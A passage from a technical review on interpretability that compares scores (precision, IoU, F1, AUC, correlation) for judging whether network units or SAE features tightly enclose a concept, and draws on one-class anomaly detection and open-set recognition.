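Many researchers skip the threshold and look at the inputs that activate a unit most. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes an influential version from 2015, in which Zhou and co-workers showed people the 60 pictures that most strongly activated a unit. If 50 of the pictures showed lamps, the unit had a precision of 0.83. Units with a precision above 0.75 counted as object detectors.

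Such a test gives almost no information about false negatives. Gale and colleagues worked with 721,536 photographs in 1,000 classes, or about 720 per class. Even if the 60 photographs that activate a unit most strongly all come from one class, they make up only about 8% of it, and the unit might not respond to the rest. The test can also miss false positives, because the next 5,000 photographs in the ranking could show anything. The precision of 0.83 is correct for a threshold just below the activation of the sixtieth photograph, but few people who call the unit a "lamp detector" have that threshold in mind.

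This method is attractive because raters need to look at only 60 pictures per unit. A common compromise, top-and-random sampling, takes half the inputs from those that activate the unit most and half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues tried it with 25 of each. If a concept covers 1% of the data, 25 random inputs contain an example only about one time in five, so raters still learn little about what the unit misses. Weighting the inputs to correct for oversampling strong activations would remove the bias, as they note, but with so few random inputs the result would be very noisy.

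### What each score rewards

The earlier unit that fired on 15 of 20 examples and on 10 of the 180 other inputs gets quite different marks from different scores:

| Score | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of inputs on which unit and label agree | 0.93 |
| IoU | Overlap of unit and concept, divided by everything in either | 0.50 |
| F1 | Twice the overlap, divided by the sum of the two sizes | 0.67 |
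| AUC | Chance that a random example of the concept activates the unit more than a random other input | 0.85 |
| Correlation | How closely activation and label rise and fall together | 0.63 |

(The AUC here treats the unit as simply on or off and counts ties as half.)

IoU and F1 always rank units in the same order, because F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). Both exclude inputs where the concept is absent and the unit is inactive, so adding thousands of easy negatives doesn't improve either score. Both scores depend on the activation threshold.

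AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the share of pairs, each matching an input that shows the concept with one that doesn't, in which the unit activates more strongly on the input that shows the concept. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues used this score to build a labelling method called INVERT, described in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*. For each unit, INVERT searches for the label with the highest AUC, including labels combined with "and", "or" and "not". INVERT needs only whole-picture labels.

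INVERT was tested on output neurons, whose correct labels are known from the task. In three ImageNet classifiers, it found the right label for 73% to 87% of the neurons, against about 19% for Network Dissection. However, these neurons have no spatial map and the pixel masks came from bounding boxes, so the comparison used Network Dissection well outside its usual setting. On two segmentation networks, which do produce maps, INVERT scored 98.8% to Network Dissection's 95.1% on one, and the two methods tied on the other.

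A unit can have a high AUC and still fit a concept poorly. For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs show the concept, 200 others activate the unit more strongly than any of those 100, and the remaining 9,700 activate it less. The AUC is 1 − 200/9,900, or 0.98, but none of the 200 inputs with the strongest activations shows the concept, and no threshold gives an F1 above 0.5. Bykov and colleagues also found that a single narrow class usually had the highest AUC, so they added an option to reject labels that cover too small a share of the data.

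INVERT also gives a p-value for the hypothesis that the AUC is 0.5. A low p-value helps rule out labels that match by chance, but it is weak evidence of a close match. With 50 pictures of a class among 50,000, an AUC of 0.58 already differs significantly from chance. The usual 5% level is also much too lenient when the search picks the best of 1,473 candidate labels, as it did with ImageNet classes and broader categories.

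Correlation uses the full range of activations. It is the covariance of activation and label across the inputs, divided by the product of their standard deviations. A unit scores high when its activation is uniformly strong on the concept and uniformly weak elsewhere. If a concept covers 1% of the data and a unit fires on exactly those inputs, at a strength of 1 on half of them and 10 on the other half, its F1 at a threshold of zero is 1, but its correlation with the label is only 0.77. Enclosure concerns where a unit fires, not how strongly, so F1 or IoU at a stated threshold measures it more directly.

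### The rare-concept trap

The separation error μ(C Δ θ) equals one minus the accuracy. Like the error over the whole space, it can favour a unit that never fires when the concept is rare. Suppose the concept makes up 1% of the data:

| Unit | Missed examples | False alarms | Error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Fires on the whole concept and on other inputs making up 2% of the data | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

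The unit that never fires has half the error and an accuracy of 99%. F1 reverses the order because it measures the error against the sizes of the two sets. The symmetric difference is what remains of both sets after removing the overlap from each:

μ(C Δ θ) = μ(C) + μ(θ) − 2μ(C ∩ θ)

Since F1 is 2μ(C ∩ θ) divided by μ(C) + μ(θ), it follows that

F1 = 1 − μ(C Δ θ) / (μ(C) + μ(θ))

For the silent unit this gives 1 − 0.01/0.01 = 0, and for the other 1 − 0.02/(0.01 + 0.03) = 0.5.

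A feature that misses a small concept entirely can still have a low error, because the concept makes up little of the data. Zhang and colleagues had this problem in a search they reported in the June 2026 version of their preprint. They trained a ReLU SAE on synthetic two-dimensional data and looked for the combination of features with the lowest separation error. The best pair had an error of 0.0026. When they required a third feature, the search, which ranked features by their individual errors, added one that had no false positives but missed target data making up 12% of the total. The resulting unit missed almost all of the target and had an error of 0.1253. They recommend using F1 or IoU instead of error.

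Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of negatives on which the unit doesn't fire. It avoids this problem because a unit that never fires scores only 50%. But it can make a detector of rare things look better than it is. The earlier unit has a balanced accuracy of 85%, even though only one in 75 of its firings is correct.

### Two tests for the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues asked whether a score can distinguish the right label from one that is too narrow or too broad. They brought 19 earlier evaluation methods into one framework, in which every evaluation compares the unit's activation with the presence of the concept on each input. The methods differ in their score, in the source and detail of their labels, and in the inputs they use. The shared framework let the researchers test 18 scores on equal terms.

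In the missing labels test, each input that shows the concept loses its label with probability one half. This imitates a label that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. In the extra labels test, random inputs gain the label until the number of positives has doubled. This imitates a label that is too general, such as "animal" for a unit that responds to dogs. The score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled all scores to a common range and counted a fall only if it exceeded 0.001. A score passes if it falls for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests. They tested real units from vision and language models, with eight settings in all, and simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

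The table below uses the earlier convention for precision and recall, so what Oikarinen and colleagues call recall appears as precision. For other scores that depend on direction, "label as truth" means treating the unit as a predictor of the label, as INVERT does. Each percentage is the share of real units whose score fell.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
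| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC, unit as truth | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| AUPRC, label as truth | 99.2% | 95.6% | Borderline |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | Borderline |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy, unit as truth | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fail |
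| Balanced accuracy, label as truth | 64.2% | 99.5% | Fail |
| AUC, unit as truth | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| AUC, label as truth (INVERT) | 52.8% | 99.99% | Fail |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | Fail |
| Spearman, top-and-random sample | 80.0% | 59.8% | Fail |

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. With the label as truth, it fails only in simulation, when the concept covers about half the data. Weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI) favours labels that are common among the strongest activations and rare elsewhere, and its result depends on the parameters the researcher chooses.

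Some metrics barely change when the labels for a perfect unit's concept become wrong. For example, a unit might fire on exactly the 100 inputs, out of 10,000, that show its concept. If 50 of those inputs lose their label, the unit still fires on every labelled input, so recall stays at 1. If 100 other inputs gain the label at random, every input the unit fires on still has the label, so precision stays at 1. In both cases, F1 falls to 0.67 and IoU to 0.5. Accuracy falls only to 0.995 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, and INVERT's AUC stays above 0.99 when half the labels are removed.

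These last two scores would work better on a common concept. If a concept applies to a fraction γ of the data, a perfect unit's accuracy falls by γ/2 in the missing labels test and by γ in the extra labels test, so both drops approach zero as the concept gets rarer. The drops in F1 and IoU don't depend on γ. The choice of score is especially important for SAE features because they are active on very few inputs.

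Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on ImageNet with true subclasses and superclasses from a dictionary of word meanings. The percentages changed for some scores, but the scores that had passed before still passed. This addresses the possible objection that real labelling mistakes are not random.

The tests are easy to pass, since a fall of just over 0.001 is enough. In a further comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known concepts, mostly in final layers, and checked whether each score ranked the correct pairs of unit and label above the incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is near 0, correlation came first with 0.88, followed by cosine similarity with 0.87, AUPRC with 0.84, F1 and IoU with 0.81, INVERT's AUC with 0.76, and precision alone with 0.67. However, adding a constant to every activation, which the next layer could cancel, cut cosine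 similarity's result on one set of units from 0.90 to 0.04. These results show which score best picks a label from a list, but a unit's correct label can score highest even if the unit makes many errors.

### Measurements on hidden units

Gale and colleagues applied several scores to 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, using only photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly. For each unit, they searched for the class and threshold with the highest informedness, which is recall plus the share of negatives below the threshold, minus one. Even at these thresholds, the most selective units had low recall, a high false-alarm rate, or both. The same was true of units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier work had called object detectors based on Network Dissection.

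The same units scored much higher on precision among the top 60 pictures. They also scored much higher on class-conditional mean activity selectivity, which is the difference between a unit's mean activation on a class and on everything else, divided by the sum of the two means. Suppose a unit fires with equal strength on 10% of a class and on 1% of all other pictures. Its mean activation is 10 times higher on the class, so its selectivity is 9/11, or 0.82 out of 1. But in a collection the size of Gale and colleagues', the unit would fire on about 72 pictures from the class and 7,200 from outside it.

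Single units can do far better than this. Gale and colleagues cite earlier work by Bowers and co-workers, who trained small recurrent networks to remember sequences of words. Some units in those networks were more active for every word containing a given letter than for any word without it. Such units appeared only when the network had to remember several words at once, not when it learned words one at a time. None of the image units came close to separating a class this well. But Gale and colleagues scored the AlexNet units against whole object classes, and a unit that responds to wings would fail as a detector of any one kind of bird. Their results are strong evidence against calling the units "object detectors", but they don't show whether some of the units match a part or a texture.

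The share of a neuron's firings that are wrong depends partly on how common the concept is. Dalal and colleagues wanted to give each label an error margin to show users how far to trust it, but they mistake the neuron's false positive rate for this share. For the buffet neuron at 20% of its maximum, they give a margin of 12.4% and conclude that at most about that share of detections are wrong. The 12.4% is actually the share of pictures without a buffet on which the neuron fires. If one picture in a hundred shows a buffet, about 94% of the neuron's firings would be wrong, even with the full 83.6% recall measured at a threshold of zero.

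They also checked whether the margins carry over from Google Images to the relabelled ADE20K photographs. Many false-alarm rates fell, for example from 85.0% to 44.9% for "central reservation" at a threshold of zero, but the rate for "buffet" at 20% of maximum doubled from 12.4% to 25.8%. Across 33 concepts and groups of related concepts and four thresholds, the rate was significantly lower on ADE20K in 72 of 132 tests. A pooled test found a strong overall decrease, but it adds little because it included only concepts that had already passed. A false-alarm rate therefore depends on the collection of pictures as well as the unit.

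*Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, argues that high recall with low precision makes neuron labels unreliable, and claims that the group's own labels have high recall and high precision. The 2024 figures for single neurons show high recall at a threshold of zero and few false alarms at 60% of maximum, but not both at the same threshold.

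Fereidouni and colleagues compared neurons in Google's roughly two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with features from SAEs trained on it. They listed the 80 units with the highest mean activation for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of the listed neurons appeared in all four lists, compared with about 18% of the listed features from an SAE with 16,000 features. So the SAE features were more specialised, but many still responded strongly to every part of speech.

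They then measured how far a unit's activation levels differ between concepts. With k concepts, let fᵢ be the distribution of activations on concept i and M the average of these distributions. The separability of the unit is

√[(H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k]

where H is entropy. It is 0 if the unit behaves identically on all the concepts and 1 if their activations never overlap. On the news articles the average over units rose from 0.37 in the model itself to 0.65 in the SAE with 16,000 features and 0.71 in one with 65,000. On a set of texts labelled by emotion it rose only from 0.32 to 0.43 and 0.45.

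Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to erase concepts, using either SAE features or the model's neurons. Erasure with SAE features was more selective in 38 of 40 comparisons when they damped activations according to how typical each level was of the concept, but in only 19 of 40 when they switched the relevant units off entirely. This supports their view that an on-or-off threshold discards useful information.

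The rise in separability is weaker evidence that features fit their concepts closely. By definition, a unit's separability is 1 if all its activations belong to one concept, so a feature that fires on a single sports article out of thousands scores 1 even though its recall is near zero. Its F1 would also be near zero. Zhang and colleagues could compute F1 on their synthetic data, where they knew the extent of each concept. The best single feature of a ReLU SAE reached an F1 of 1 for one cluster of points, and 0.41 for another that no flat boundary could separate from its neighbours.

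## What one-class anomaly detection contributes

A score on labelled data measures how a unit behaves only on inputs like those in the dataset. Whether the unit tightly encloses a concept also depends on how it responds to all other inputs, and no set of negative examples can represent them all. For example, a few thousand photographs can cover snow reasonably well, but the inputs without snow include X-rays, scanned contracts and television static.

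Engineers who monitor machines face the same imbalance. *One-Class Classification* (Khan and Madden, 2013) describes a machine whose normal operation is easy to record. Most of its possible faults have never occurred, and waiting for them could be expensive or dangerous. An ordinary classifier is little help, because one trained only to tell fruit from vegetables will label a cat as one or the other.

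One-class classification learns a boundary around the only class that has examples. The share of held-out examples that fall outside the boundary estimates the false negative rate. But as Khan and Madden stress, examples of one class can't be used to estimate the false positive rate, so it is hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit. The methods below differ mainly in the assumption they use to make up for the missing estimate.

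### Learning a boundary from examples alone

Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, set out the one-class support vector machine. It passes each of n examples xᵢ through a transformation Φ and looks for a flat boundary with nearly all the transformed examples on one side and the origin on the other, as far from the origin as possible. Training minimizes

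½‖w‖² − r + (1/αn) Σ sᵢ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ r − sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0.

Here w is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, r is a threshold, and the boundary lies at a distance r/‖w‖ from the origin. The slack sᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of the threshold. The researcher chooses α, a number between 0 and 1. (The usual name for it is ν, which already stands for the ambient distribution here.)

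The parameter α limits how many of the n training examples the boundary may leave out. The solution has the form w = Σ aᵢΦ(xᵢ), where the weights aᵢ add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/(αn). Every example outside the boundary has the maximum weight, so there can be at most αn of them. At least αn examples must have a positive weight, or the weights could not add up to 1. The examples with positive weight are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary. With 200 examples and α = 0.05, at most 10 examples lie outside and at least 10 are support vectors.

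The shape of the region depends on the kernel k(x, y) = Φ(x)·Φ(y), which measures the similarity of two inputs. A new input x counts as a member of the class when

Σ aᵢ k(xᵢ, x) ≥ r

If Φ leaves the input unchanged, this region is a half-space, like the one where a ReLU feature with bias −r is active. A Gaussian kernel gives a bounded region. Its value falls towards zero as two inputs move apart, so the sum drops below any positive r far from all the examples.

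Support vector data description (SVDD), which David Tax and Robert Duin developed, uses a ball instead. It looks for a centre c and a radius R that minimize

R² + P Σ sᵢ

subject to ‖xᵢ − c‖² ≤ R² + sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0.

The method finds the smallest soft ball around the data. A large penalty P makes the ball include nearly every example, while a small one lets it shrink and leave some outside. A plain ball fits elongated data badly. For example, if a concept's activations fill a strip 10 units long and 1 unit wide, a ball around the strip has about eight times its area. A kernel allows other shapes. With a Gaussian kernel and P = 1/(αn), the method gives the same region as the one-class support vector machine, because the kernel puts all transformed inputs on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, where a ball and a flat boundary cut off the same kind of cap.

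Khan and Madden report that both methods work best with a Gaussian kernel, but both still require an assumption about the missing class. The origin serves as a guess about where the anomalies lie, an issue Khan and Madden call the problem of origin. SVDD also tends to reject genuine examples from sparse parts of the class when the density varies a lot. A narrow kernel encloses each training example in its own small region, so new examples fall outside, while a wide kernel produces a boundary close to a plain ball.

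Ruff and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, let a neural network φ learn the space in which the ball should be small. In the simpler version of their method, Deep SVDD, training minimizes

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wₗ‖²

where Wₗ are the weights of layer l and the second term keeps them small. The distance from φ(x) to the centre c then serves as the anomaly score.

A network can bring this objective's distance term to zero by sending every input to c, but this solution is useless because every anomaly also gets a perfect score. Ruff and colleagues take several steps to prevent it. They fix c before training, usually at the mean output of the untrained network, and keep it away from the output that all-zero weights would produce. They leave out bias terms, since a network could otherwise set its weights to zero and produce c from the biases alone. They also avoid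 bounded activation functions such as the sigmoid, because a unit pushed to its limit outputs nearly the same value for every input and so acts as a bias. These measures exclude the constant solutions that Ruff and colleagues identify, but they don't guarantee that the network preserves the distinctions a user cares about.

### Anomaly detection as classification

A more principled way to define a tight boundary is as the edge of the smallest region that contains a given share of the class, such as 95%. This region is called a minimum-volume set. Under mild conditions, it consists of the points where the density of examples exceeds some threshold. Any other region with the same share would replace some dense areas with sparse ones, which need more volume to hold the same number of examples.

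Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, replace volume with a reference distribution that the researcher chooses. It plays the part of ν, although their own letter for it is μ. Let Q be the distribution of the concept's examples and h its density relative to ν, so h = 10 means that examples are ten times as concentrated at that point as reference inputs are. For a level ρ (rho), the target is the set where h > ρ, and the error of a region θ is

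ν(θ Δ {h > ρ})

This is the tight-enclosure error with {h > ρ} in place of the concept C, but h is unknown. Steinwart and colleagues know of no method that estimates this error from examples with guaranteed accuracy, and they strongly doubt that one can exist.

They therefore turn the task into ordinary classification, with the concept's examples as positives and inputs drawn from ν as negatives. The classification risk is

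(miss rate + ρ × share of reference inputs inside θ) / (1 + ρ)

where the miss rate is the share of Q outside θ. Both quantities can come from samples. Steinwart and colleagues prove that the symmetric difference approaches zero exactly when this risk approaches its minimum. Their result gives a justification for a common trick, in which a practitioner generates artificial negatives and trains a standard classifier against them, provided the artificial negatives come from the chosen reference distribution and the classifier weighs the two sets to match ρ.

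In the earlier example on a line, the concept is the interval from 0 to 1, and ν is uniform from −5 to 5. If the examples are spread evenly over the concept, h is 10 inside it and 0 outside, so {h > ρ} is the concept for any ρ between 0 and 10.

| The unit fires on | Tight-enclosure error | Risk at ρ = 5 | Risk at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers below 5 | 0.9 | 0.833 | 0.333 |
| Numbers below 2 | 0.6 | 0.583 | 0.233 |
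| Numbers between −0.1 and 1.1 | 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.040 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Exactly the concept | 0 | 0.083 | 0.033 |

Even a perfect unit has a positive risk, because some reference inputs fall inside the concept and the formula counts them as negatives. At ρ = 5, a unit's risk always exceeds this minimum by 5/6 of its tight-enclosure error, so the two measures rank the units identically, and both give the silent unit an undeserved second place among the four imperfect units. At ρ = 0.5, a missed example adds far more to the risk than a stray firing does, and the silent unit ranks last.

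This agreement depends on examples being spread evenly over the concept, which real examples rarely are. Most photographs of snow show mountains, streets and ski slopes, so the density may fall below ρ for snow on a beach or in a glass globe. The anomaly detector's ideal region would then exclude those images, and a unit that correctly fired on them would be counted as wrong. Raising ρ would exclude more examples of the concept, while lowering it would include more inputs outside the concept.

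The symmetric difference can also be much larger than the excess risk if many reference inputs have a density close to ρ. The two shrink together if the density falls steeply at the edge of the target set. Steinwart and colleagues describe this with an exponent q, which is larger when fewer reference inputs have a density near ρ. The symmetric difference is then at most a constant times the excess risk raised to the power q/(1 + q). With q = 1, the bound uses the square root of the excess risk, so an excess risk of 0.0001 guarantees only that the symmetric difference is at most 0.01 times the constant.

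Unlike the engineer, someone testing a unit can usually look at a new picture and decide whether it shows snow. In those cases, they can estimate the tight-enclosure error directly from labelled samples of ν. The classification risk is more useful for points in activation space that correspond to no known input, because nobody can label those by looking. It needs no labels for reference points, only the assumption that few of them belong to the concept.

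It also shows missed examples when the concept occupies so little of the space that a unit that never fires has a tight-enclosure error near zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing the two distributions as another remedy. If half of ν's inputs come from the observed data and half from probes, the separation error is at most twice the tight-enclosure error, so a unit cannot score well while failing on real data.

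### Open space and the trouble with volume

Researchers in image recognition arrived at a related measure by asking what a classifier does with objects from classes it has never met. Scheirer and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, define open space as the part of the input space far from any known example of the class. The open space risk of a region θ is

volume of θ in open space / total volume of θ

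with both volumes measured inside a large ball that contains the known examples. Their objective adds this risk to the ordinary error on training data. Without that second term, the tiniest region around a single example would be ideal.

On the line, suppose that open space begins 0.5 beyond the concept. Within the range from −5 to 5, the unit that fires below 2 covers a length of 7, of which 5 is open space, so its risk is 5/7, or 0.71. If the range began at −50, the risk would be 50/52, or 0.96. The risk for any half-space approaches 1 as the range grows, while the risk for the region between −0.1 and 1.1 stays at 0. Unlike the tight-enclosure error, this ratio doesn't depend on how small the concept is compared with the whole space, because the denominator includes only the unit's own region.

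Scheirer and colleagues reduced the risk of a linear classifier by adding a second flat boundary parallel to the first. The region between the two boundaries is an unbounded slab, the same shape that a range of activations gives.

Volume is a reasonable guide to tightness in one or two dimensions, but a poor one in the high-dimensional spaces where units operate. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d, so a ball with a radius 10% too large has 1.21 times the right volume in 2 dimensions and about 13,800 times in 100. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on image embeddings with 768 dimensions, where the factor would be about 6 × 10³¹.

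Two regions with very different volumes may accept almost the same inputs. Suppose a concept's activations follow a standard normal distribution in each of 100 independent directions. Enlarging a ball around their mean until it contains 99% of them instead of 95% multiplies its volume by about 80 but increases its radius by only 4.5%. In 2 dimensions, the same change in recall multiplies the area by 1.5. An analyst who compared volumes in 100 dimensions would judge the larger ball far too loose, even though hardly any inputs might fall between the two.

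A uniform ν has the opposite fault, since it makes every closed region look tight. In 100 dimensions, a ball fills about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ of the smallest cube around it. Random points in the cube would all miss the ball, and they would also miss a ball with 13,800 times the volume.

Khan and Madden recount that Tax and Duin used artificial outliers to tune their method, estimating a region's volume from the share of random points that fell inside it. Drawing the points from a cube became useless as the number of dimensions grew, because a ball fills 0.25% of its cube in 10 dimensions and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of it in 30. Drawing them from a ball fitted closely around the data worked better, but their experiments suggested that even this was feasible only up to about 30 dimensions. Language models have thousands of dimensions, so testing a unit in one means choosing probes that could plausibly occur or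 are likely to cause trouble, and counting how often the unit fires instead of measuring volume.

### Comparing a unit with a reference boundary

If a unit fires on 18% of the probes that lack its concept, its boundary may be badly placed, or the layer may represent those probes so much like the concept that any boundary around the concept would include them. A one-class boundary trained on the same activations can help to tell these cases apart. Zhang and colleagues link their strictest standard to anomaly detection in a single sentence, citing Ruff and colleagues. The procedure below is an inference from the two bodies of work, not an established protocol.

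The researcher collects the activations x that feed the unit on examples of the concept that weren't used to choose the unit, then fits a one-class support vector machine or SVDD boundary to half of them. The researcher adjusts the boundary's threshold until it accepts the same share of the other half as the unit does, so that the two have equal recall. The researcher then runs the unit and the fitted boundary on the same probes and compares their false positive rates.

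Equal recall is essential, because a region can always include fewer outsiders by excluding more of the concept. But matching the recall doesn't make a low recall acceptable. If the unit fires on only 40% of the examples, both detectors miss most of the concept.

In an invented example, a unit fires on 900 of 1,000 held-out pictures of snow. The researcher trains two references on another 1,000 snow pictures, one with a flat boundary and one with a Gaussian kernel, and sets each to accept 900 of the held-out pictures. The table gives the number of firings on 1,000 probes without snow.

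| Probes without snow | Unit | Flat reference | Closed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ordinary photographs | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| 300 pale scenes (sand, salt flats, cloud) | 60 | 20 | 12 |
| 200 pictures of static | 110 | 96 | 3 |
| Total | 180 | 132 | 30 |

On ordinary photographs, the unit does slightly better than either reference. This is unsurprising if the network was trained on many such photographs, since the references were trained only on snow.

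On pale scenes, the unit does much worse than a flat boundary learned without negatives. At least one half-space with the same recall therefore excludes most of the sand and cloud, so the problem is where this unit's boundary lies. With 300 probes, the gap is unlikely to be chance. If 8 of the pale scenes trigger both the unit and the closed reference, the difference between the two is 16 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.3.

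Pictures of static fall inside both flat boundaries but rarely inside the closed one, which suggests that the open-ended shape causes the error. The evidence is weaker here, because a flat boundary trained against examples of static might have excluded them. If 100 pictures of static had also fallen inside the closed boundary, the more likely explanation would be that this layer places static close to snow, and another layer might be a better place to look for a unit.

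The 18% total depends on the mix of probes. The unit would look far better with 800 ordinary photographs and 200 of the others, so the individual rows are more informative than the total.

Any unit looks good against a weak reference, so the researcher should try several kernel widths, choose among them without using the probes that will decide the comparison, and report how much the result varies with width. Deep SVDD is less suitable as a reference because it learns a new space from the inputs. Its success would show that some network can enclose the concept, not that a tighter boundary exists around the activations this unit receives.

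The training guarantees of one-class anomaly detection do not carry over to network units. A one-class method places its boundary to enclose its examples, and α limits how many it leaves out. An SAE feature or a classifier's neuron gets its boundary from training with a different goal, which does not reward staying inactive in empty regions. A unit can therefore be loose and still do what it was trained to do, and it is partly luck if a unit is tight.

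The guarantees for evaluation do carry over to units. The equivalence that Steinwart and colleagues prove holds for any measurable region, however it was produced, including the region where a unit fires. For a unit chosen in advance, the miss rate estimated from 1,000 held-out examples is within about 0.043 of the true rate with 95% confidence. This follows from a standard bound that holds for any distribution. A sample of 1,000 reference inputs gives an equally accurate estimate of the share on which the unit fires.

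### Concept models built as regions

Some interpretability researchers fit a region to the concept directly instead of searching for an existing unit. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out that concept activation vectors need a flat boundary between examples and non-examples, which may not exist. They imagine a classifier of tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Its last hidden layer must make the four classes linearly separable, but that does not make "striped" linearly separable from "plain". If the tigers are at (1, 1), the zebras at (−1, −1), the lions at (1, −1) and the cows at (−1, 1), a straight line can separate any one class from the other three. But no line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones, because both pairs have the same midpoint, (0, 0), which would have to lie on both sides of the line.

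Their alternative is a support vector classifier with a radial kernel, one that depends only on the distance between two points. The underlying idea is a concept density,

average similarity to the examples − average similarity to the non-examples

and the concept's region is roughly where this is positive. It can consist of several separate clusters. Rotating the whole activation space changes nothing, since distances stay the same.

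Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on handwritten digits, heartbeats and photographs of birds, with 200 examples and 200 non-examples per concept. It classified held-out inputs substantially more accurately than the linear method, especially in deeper layers. For each class, they also calculated the share of members that fall inside each concept's region. Across pairs of class and concept, these shares correlated with the true proportion of members that show the concept at 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. The correlations for the standard concept activation vector score were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52. But that score measures how often moving towards the concept raises the predicted probability of the class, so there is no particular reason to expect it to match the true proportion.

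The same researchers recovered the five grades of prostate cancer from a network that predicts mortality, with accuracies of 90% to 100%. This is little evidence about whether curved regions help, because they used a linear kernel. The network also received the two Gleason scores from which doctors calculate the grade, so its input already contained the information.

A concept activation region, which is not a one-class boundary, can fail badly far from the data. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of similarities plus a constant b. Far from every example and non-example, the similarities shrink to zero and only b remains. If b is positive, the region contains everything far from the data, and nothing in the training prevents this. The one-class support vector machine avoids the problem by requiring the sum of similarities to exceed a positive threshold. Adding inputs from a reference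 distribution to the non-examples, an idea drawn from Steinwart and colleagues' framework, would also push the classifier to exclude distant points.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, find regions without labels. They model a language model's activations as a mixture of up to 32,000 Gaussians. Each Gaussian has a centre, ten learned directions in which its members vary, and independent noise in every coordinate. This model, a mixture of factor analyzers, describes an activation by the region it falls in and its position relative to that region's centre. They trained 12 such mixtures on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using 100 million activations for each. Some regions were narrow, such as one around the word "National", while others covered a theme such as film genres.

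There are two ways to decide whether an activation belongs to a region, and they have very different consequences for enclosure. One is the likelihood p(x | k), the density of Gaussian k at x. Requiring it to exceed a threshold gives a closed ellipsoid. The other is the responsibility

πₖ p(x | k) / Σⱼ πⱼ p(x | j)

where πₖ is the weight of Gaussian k in the mixture. Responsibilities add up to 1 everywhere, so even the strangest activation belongs to some region.

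Suppose two Gaussians on a line have equal weights, one centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and the other at 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The second has a responsibility above one half for every number above 1.66, and also for every number below −4.33, because its density falls more slowly. At −10 its responsibility is practically 1, although that point is seven standard deviations from its centre and on the far side of the other Gaussian. As in a Top-K SAE, competition produces a region in two pieces, and here both extend without limit. Thresholding the likelihood therefore gives a better reference boundary than thresholding the responsibility.

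One Gaussian often covers only part of a concept. Shafran and colleagues asked a language model, for each of 670 regions, how many of the three nearest regions shared its theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. For example, the regions for happiness and surprise belong to a neighbourhood of emotions. The happiness region would have high precision but low recall if it were scored against "emotion". The natural remedy is to count an activation if it falls in any of several related regions.

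Other concepts depend on where an activation lies within its region. Shafran and colleagues tested whether they could change a model's answers by intervening on parts of their decomposition. Using only the regions' centres worked about as well as using the full decomposition for the continent, country or language associated with an entity. But for the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, using only the centres reduced accuracy from 80% to 39%. No set of whole regions is likely to enclose that concept.

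They also compared how much of each decomposition was interpretable, and found a share of 0.96 for their method and 0.29 for SAEs, but the two figures come from different tests. For SAEs, a language model judged whether a feature's published description fitted the context. For the offsets within a region, students judged whether the nearest neighbours shared a theme that distant members lacked. Neither test counts the inputs on which a region or feature responds wrongly.

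*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering given concepts from activations, includes a method for matching one of these Gaussians to a label. It calculates each Gaussian's responsibility for labelled activations and selects the one whose responsibility is consistently high for the concept and low for unrelated activations. It then represents the concept by the flat subspace of all points Lq + m, where m is the Gaussian's centre, L holds the learned directions and q is any list of numbers. This keeps the directions in which the concept varies but discards the limits on how far it varies, so the subspace no longer shows where the concept ends.

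## Testing for errors outside the data

A unit's tight-enclosure error is undefined until the researcher chooses an ambient distribution ν, and two reasonable choices can lead to opposite rankings of the same two units. Because ν puts weight on regions outside the data, the researcher also has to create or collect inputs there.

### How much weight unseen inputs should get

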